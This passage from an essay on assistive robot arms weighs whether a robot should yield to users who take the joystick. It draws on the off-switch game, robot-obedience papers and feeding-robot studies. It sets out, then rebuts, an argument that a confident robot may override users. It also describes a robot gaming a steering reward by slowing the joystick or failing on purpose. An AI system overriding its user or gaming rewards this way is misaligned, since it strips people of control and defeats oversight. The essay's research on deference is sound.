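Researchers could first ask users to choose a path they like for each of several everyday deliveries. The arm would follow that path on randomly chosen days and a path they had rejected on the others. Users would see the plan in advance and could take the joystick at any time. After a push, the robot would randomly either adopt the new path or hand over control. Researchers could then check how well continued input, timing and the response to offers predicted whether the user had corrected a path they liked.

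Some corrections on approved paths would happen because the person changed their mind or was interrupted by a phone call, not because they wanted control. A short interview using the recording of each delivery could identify some of these cases. The participants would need to include people who are slow to release a joystick, people with tremor and people who use breath or head controls. A method tested only on students with steady hands might classify every slow release as an attempt to steer.

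## Whether the robot should yield when its own path is good

Suppose the robot correctly infers that the user likes its planned path for the cup and took the joystick only to have control. Suppose also that the robot would move the cup better than the user, with less tilting and in half the time. It must still decide whether to hand over control or keep steering.

### The argument for carrying on

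The argument against yielding has three steps:

1. A correction matters only as evidence about which path is best for the user.
2. A user who wants to steer would have made the correction whatever path the robot had planned, so it carries no such evidence.
3. A robot that is confident in its path therefore has no reason to yield, and may carry on.

If this is right, a robot that gets better at recognising control-asserting corrections should override more of them.

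The reasoning draws on two papers about when a machine should defer to a person, though neither recommends ignoring a user who wants to steer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot that is about to act and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. It aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly how much the plan is worth to them.

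Suppose the robot's plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the user and a 10% chance of being worth −5, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. Waiting for the user's decision is worth 0.9 if the user stops the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the human chooses rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. But if the user stops the plan half the time, whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the robot does better by acting at once.

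They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × P(correction)

r measures how much more likely the human is to allow the plan as its value rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. If "value" means only the quality of the path, r is 0 for a user who would take the joystick on any path. The robot can then only lose by waiting, just as it would if lightning sometimes switched it off.

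In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a human who gives an order at each step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. They proved that a robot can do at least as well as one that always obeys if it infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on its best estimate. Always obeying is best only if the human never gives a wrong order. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best by the human's own preferences. By this standard, someone who steers the cup along a worse path than the robot's is giving a wrong order.

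An assistive arm could easily keep to its own path, because the joystick moves the arm only if the software passes the command on. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) point out that a robot built only to maximise task performance would ignore the joystick.

### Giving steering a value

The first step of the argument fails if the user values steering, so that each second at the joystick lowers their total cost by s. Suppose the robot's path costs 1. The user's path costs 4 and takes 60 seconds to steer, and the user values each second at 0.1:

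robot carries on: 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 1

robot yields: 4 − 0.1 × 60 = −2

Yielding has the lower total cost, even though the cup takes a worse path. With these numbers, yielding is better whenever s is above 0.05.

The off-switch result now supports yielding too, because its proof doesn't depend on what makes a plan valuable to the human. Suppose the robot is certain about both paths but assigns a 30% probability to s being 0.1 and a 70% probability to s being 0. Carrying on is better than yielding by 3 if s is 0, and worse by 3 if s is 0.1. A user who wants to steer takes the joystick and one who doesn't leaves it alone, so a push is evidence about s even though it gives the robot no information about the path. If the robot ignores the joystick, it gains 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 on average compared with always yielding. If it lets the user decide, it gains 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, because it carries on only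 when s is 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone who shouldn't have an off switch. They say the same argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is a limited capacity to reason. A weak hand may make someone steer badly without making them wrong to want to steer.

Milli and colleagues' simulations also support the reply. Their simulated robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features. When the robot's list left out features that mattered to the human, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient and didn't cause this harm. Likewise, a robot that scores only paths leaves out who is steering, which matters to a user who wants control. The comparison is loose,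 because the missing features in the simulations described the actions themselves, not who carried them out.

Milli and colleagues suggest a check that an arm could use. The robot obeys the first ten orders, even when it would have chosen differently. For each order, it works out what it would have done if it had learned from that order alone. A robot with the right features would nearly always have done what was ordered, so if this robot often wouldn't have, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. For now, they want robots to err on the side of obedience.

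A robot could also defer for reasons other than uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step an AI system chooses whether to act or ask. Its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned. Placing a value on the user's steering would similarly give the robot a reason to yield, even when it knows exactly what the user wants.

### How much steering is worth

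Nobody knows how large s should be, and the robot's decision can depend entirely on it. In the example, the robot should yield to a user with an s of 0.06 but carry on for one with an s of 0.04. Experiments suggest that some people value control for its own sake, but they don't measure how much a user values a minute of control with a joystick.

The value of s also changes with the day and the task. The same person may enjoy a minute of steering over a long dinner but find it a nuisance before work. For someone who would rather do less, s is negative. At −0.05, the penalty for yielding in the example is 4 + 3 = 7, compared with 1 for carrying on, so a robot that used the same positive s for everyone would give this user unwanted work in an effort to support their autonomy.

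Rewarding the robot for every second the user steers creates another problem. The robot could halve the joystick's speed, which would make the delivery take 120 seconds and lower its calculated cost from −2 to −8. It could also carry the cup badly so that the user has to take over. The value of steering should therefore help the robot decide who steers, but should never reward the robot for making the steering last longer.

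These are good reasons not to trust any particular value of s. But setting s to 0 is also a guess, and a poor one for anyone who has just taken the joystick from a robot they know is doing well. Where possible, it makes more sense to rely on the user's own choices than on an assumed value.

### Handing over and learning nothing

The simplest response is to give the user control at once and leave the cost weights alone. A result by Orseau and Armstrong (2016), summarised by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, suggests that this needn't spoil a robot's learning. Certain algorithms still learn the best policy for their reward, as if nobody had interfered, when a human's interruptions force the robot to change what it does, provided there are some limits on how often this happens.

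The robot can record the correction in case the user did want a different path, and learn from it only after asking them.

Systems that steer a pretrained policy while it runs already work roughly like this. Under the takeover rule in *SAPS*, the user's command replaces the policy's for as long as they push, and the policy never changes. Of the 13 able-bodied users who ranked the methods on the real arm, six ranked takeover first, seven ranked one of the two blending rules first, and none ranked plain teleoperation first.

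Zhou and colleagues also tested the system at the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who worked large joysticks and buttons with his remaining shoulder movement. The assisted methods cut his task times by 15.5% on the real arm, without changing his success rate, and by 16.9% in simulation, where they also raised his success rate by 8.3%. Yet he ranked teleoperation first in both settings. On the real arm, he also rated its workload lowest, at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 for takeover and 44.2 for an equal blend.

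Zhou and colleagues suggest that his unusual expertise may explain this. He had used robot arms in many studies but had no training with the assisted methods and wasn't told which one was active. He may also have disliked losing control each time he let go of the joystick. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

*SAPS* treats the gripper differently. After a user of the real arm opens or closes it, the policy can't reverse the change for five seconds. A similar delay for steering would let users change joystick modes without losing control of the arm, but it would annoy someone who only wanted to nudge the cup and then had to wait for the policy to resume. A button for handing back control would suit both kinds of user.

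### Letting the user set the level

If users choose the assistance level themselves, the robot doesn't have to guess how much they value steering. But choosing takes effort, and most participants in Collier and colleagues' experiment didn't adjust their dial. A few clearly different levels may be easier to use than a continuous scale.

A man with quadriplegia suggested something like this in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics* (Karim, Nanavati and colleagues, 2023). He watched simulated videos of a feeding robot finding a plate. In the three versions, the user steered the robot all the way, steered it roughly to the plate and let it finish, or left everything to the robot. He ranked the middle option first and expected to use it "99% of the time", but said he would rather find the plate himself if the robot took more than 30 seconds to take over.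 He proposed a button to tell the robot when to take over. He also liked full autonomy because it would free him to do other things. He never used any of the versions himself, and few people would want to keep a chore like finding a plate.

Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot gives its user several levels of control. The user supervises the robot as it moves and can pause it at any time. After a pause, the app offers several next actions. The user can also switch to direct teleoperation at any time, moving the gripper or a single joint.

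Five people with motor impairments and a community researcher first used the system to eat a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The community researcher has a spinal cord injury and helped develop the system. Users rated it above their caregivers for control and independence. They felt in control without driving the arm, as the researchers had not introduced them to teleoperation. Choosing each bite and when to take it may have been enough to give them that feeling.

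The community researcher then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, and there he did drive the arm. Without his help, the robot picked up at least 80% of bites in five of the meals and brought at least 80% to his mouth in six. In some lighting it located his face so poorly that he didn't want it coming near his eyes, so he steered the fork to his mouth himself. This took many separate movements at first. He then found a better starting position for the arm, from which he could bring the fork straight to his mouth by turning one joint with one button.

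When the robot had trouble picking up food, he sometimes let it move above the plate, then paused it and finished by hand. He said he would have been frustrated if it had kept trying and failing, and imagined telling it, "Oh, stop. Just give me regular control." These takeovers were mostly path corrections, since the robot was failing. They show that a user may want control even when the problem is the path, if the robot is unlikely to find a better one.

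He didn't want control over everything. When the researchers discussed ways for him to adjust the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he said, "Totally automate that." He enjoyed using the robot at dinner, but at breakfast and snack time he felt he should be working, which he couldn't do while eating with it. He still found it "weirdly empowering" to decide to eat something himself, even if it took three times as long. No single value of s would fit all these preferences, but he could express them by choosing a level for each job.

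This is the experience of one user, a co-author of the paper, over five days with researchers present throughout. It is good evidence that one user's wishes vary and that he will use several levels of control if he has them, but it can't show how many other users would want to manage so many options.

### Seeing who gives way

A robot could instead estimate how insistent the user is and yield only to users who persist. Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot that estimates each user's adaptability, the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal once they see the robot heading there. The estimate falls if the user keeps pushing the other way. The robot earns 11 points for the goal it considers best and 10 for the other, and loses up to 0.32 points for each step on which it appears to be pursuing a different goal from the user.

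The penalty is a simple way to count overriding someone against the robot. Four steps of open disagreement subtract 1.28 points, more than the one point that the better goal adds. The robot therefore insists if it expects the user to give way soon, and otherwise follows them. If the designers had set the penalty at 0.1, four steps would subtract only 0.4 points, and the robot could score higher by overriding even a user who never gave in.

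In the experiment, 51 people cleared two bottles off a table with a robot. Each participant said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the robot's preferred goal. One group had a robot that always went to its preferred goal, one had a robot that followed the user, and one had the robot that estimated adaptability.

With the third robot, nine of 16 people steered to the robot's bottle on their last attempt. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed them changed bottles at any point. The robot that ignored its users scored the most points, but people trusted it significantly less than the one that estimated adaptability. Trust in the robot that estimated adaptability wasn't significantly lower than trust in the one that always followed the user.

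One bottle counted as better only because the researchers had said so, and the participants had little reason to care which one went first. Some of those who switched may have just stopped resisting the robot. With an assistive arm, the users who give way first could be those whose hands tire first, and the robot would record their fatigue as adaptability. The robot can also yield too late. In simulations, even a completely stubborn user sometimes ended up at the robot's goal because the robot was already close to it when it recognised the stubbornness.

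The method was also designed for disagreements about goals. When the robot is confident that it and the user have the same goal, it follows the joystick. This happens to suit someone who wants to steer the cup to the place the robot was already aiming for, but it also means the method never has to estimate how much that person values steering.

### Keeping options open

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, reward a robot for increasing what a person is able to do, without guessing what they want. The measure they use is called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about where things end up, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. If a user can get the cup to any of eight places, their empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot puts the cup where the user can move it to only two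 places, it falls to 1 bit. The robot's reward becomes:

reward = task reward + c × the person's empowerment

Twenty people tested the idea in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included an estimate of empowerment, and 17% when it didn't. They also rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference wasn't significant after a correction for asking several questions.

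Players' comments suggest why the gain in control was uncertain. The copilot made the craft easier to land by keeping it slow and stable, but it did this partly by weakening players' control of the side thrusters. When the researchers made c too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. They chose 0.001 because it worked best with simulated players, not because it matched how much anyone valued control.

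An arm with the same fault might hold the cup in mid-air, within easy reach of every place it could go, and resist when the user tries to put it down. Empowerment measures what people could achieve, not who moves the arm, so a robot could keep every option open without ever letting the user steer.

It also matters whose options the robot protects. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one person can leave a bystander able to bring about fewer outcomes. At a dinner table, an arm that keeps space clear for its user's next move may crowd the person sitting beside them.

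### Feeling in control without giving commands

If some users want only the feeling of control, a robot might provide it while still choosing its own path. *Control Without Control* examines what people said about two feeding robots that respond to signals users send unintentionally. One, WAFFLE, uses glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone to detect chewing and talking, and holds the next bite until the user seems ready. The other, CRAFTT, watches the user's face for signs of discomfort and adjusts its speed and how close it comes.

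Of the comments about control, 11 of 15 on the first robot and 13 of 15 on the second described feeling in control when the robot responded to the person. But only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments, both in the *WAFFLE* study. The CRAFTT participants were asked only which version they would keep using and why, so a researcher had to judge which answers were about control.

The feeling also depended on the sensors working. One *WAFFLE* user said the robot sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing, and some felt they had to stay "unnaturally still". A reliable version of either robot may be better than a joystick for someone who wants a bite to come at the right time, but it wouldn't help a user who wants to bring the cup in themselves, because the arm never follows their hand.

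A CRAFTT participant said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions." Facial expressions could influence how fast the robot approached and where it stopped, but a user who grimaces to stop a fork depends on a camera to detect the grimace and software to interpret it correctly. The researchers say designers can combine such signals with an explicit safety override.

### Why a stop must always work

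The robot can obey a stop command without working out why the user gave it. Stopping ends the movement they objected to, whether they thought the path was wrong or wanted to take charge. The user may also press the button during a spasm, but an unnecessary stop delays them by only a few seconds, whereas ignoring a deliberate one could let the fork hit their eye.

The argument for carrying on is most dangerous when the user wants the robot to stop, since a robot confident in its path would have the least reason to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what a person valued might lack some fact that the person has. For example, a user may feel a cough coming that the robot's cameras can't detect. The stop therefore has to work independently of how the robot weighs a better path against letting the user steer.

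In Nanavati and colleagues' system, the user can reach a separate emergency button, and a program checks 60 times a second that the button is connected and that nobody has pressed it. If the arm receives no all-clear for half a second, it stops, so a broken cable or a crashed program also stops it. The robot also abandons a movement towards the face if the fork meets more than 1 newton of force, about the weight of a small apple.

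The stop button has to be separate from the device that steers the arm. Nanavati and colleagues found that users couldn't operate voice control or a mouth joystick while chewing or talking, which is when they might most need to stop a fork. On a mode-switching joystick, a stop that worked in only one mode would also be unavailable whenever the joystick was in another mode. Letting go of the stick isn't a substitute, because under the rules in *SAPS* it returns control to the policy.

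Stopping the robot shouldn't automatically give the user control of the arm, since they may be unable to steer the fork away from their face. After a stop, the robot should hold still and offer a few choices, such as backing away, continuing, taking a different path or letting the user steer. The user's choice is better evidence of what they wanted than the stop was. The robot also shouldn't treat the stop as a penalty, or it may learn to avoid meals and other situations in which the user presses the stop button.
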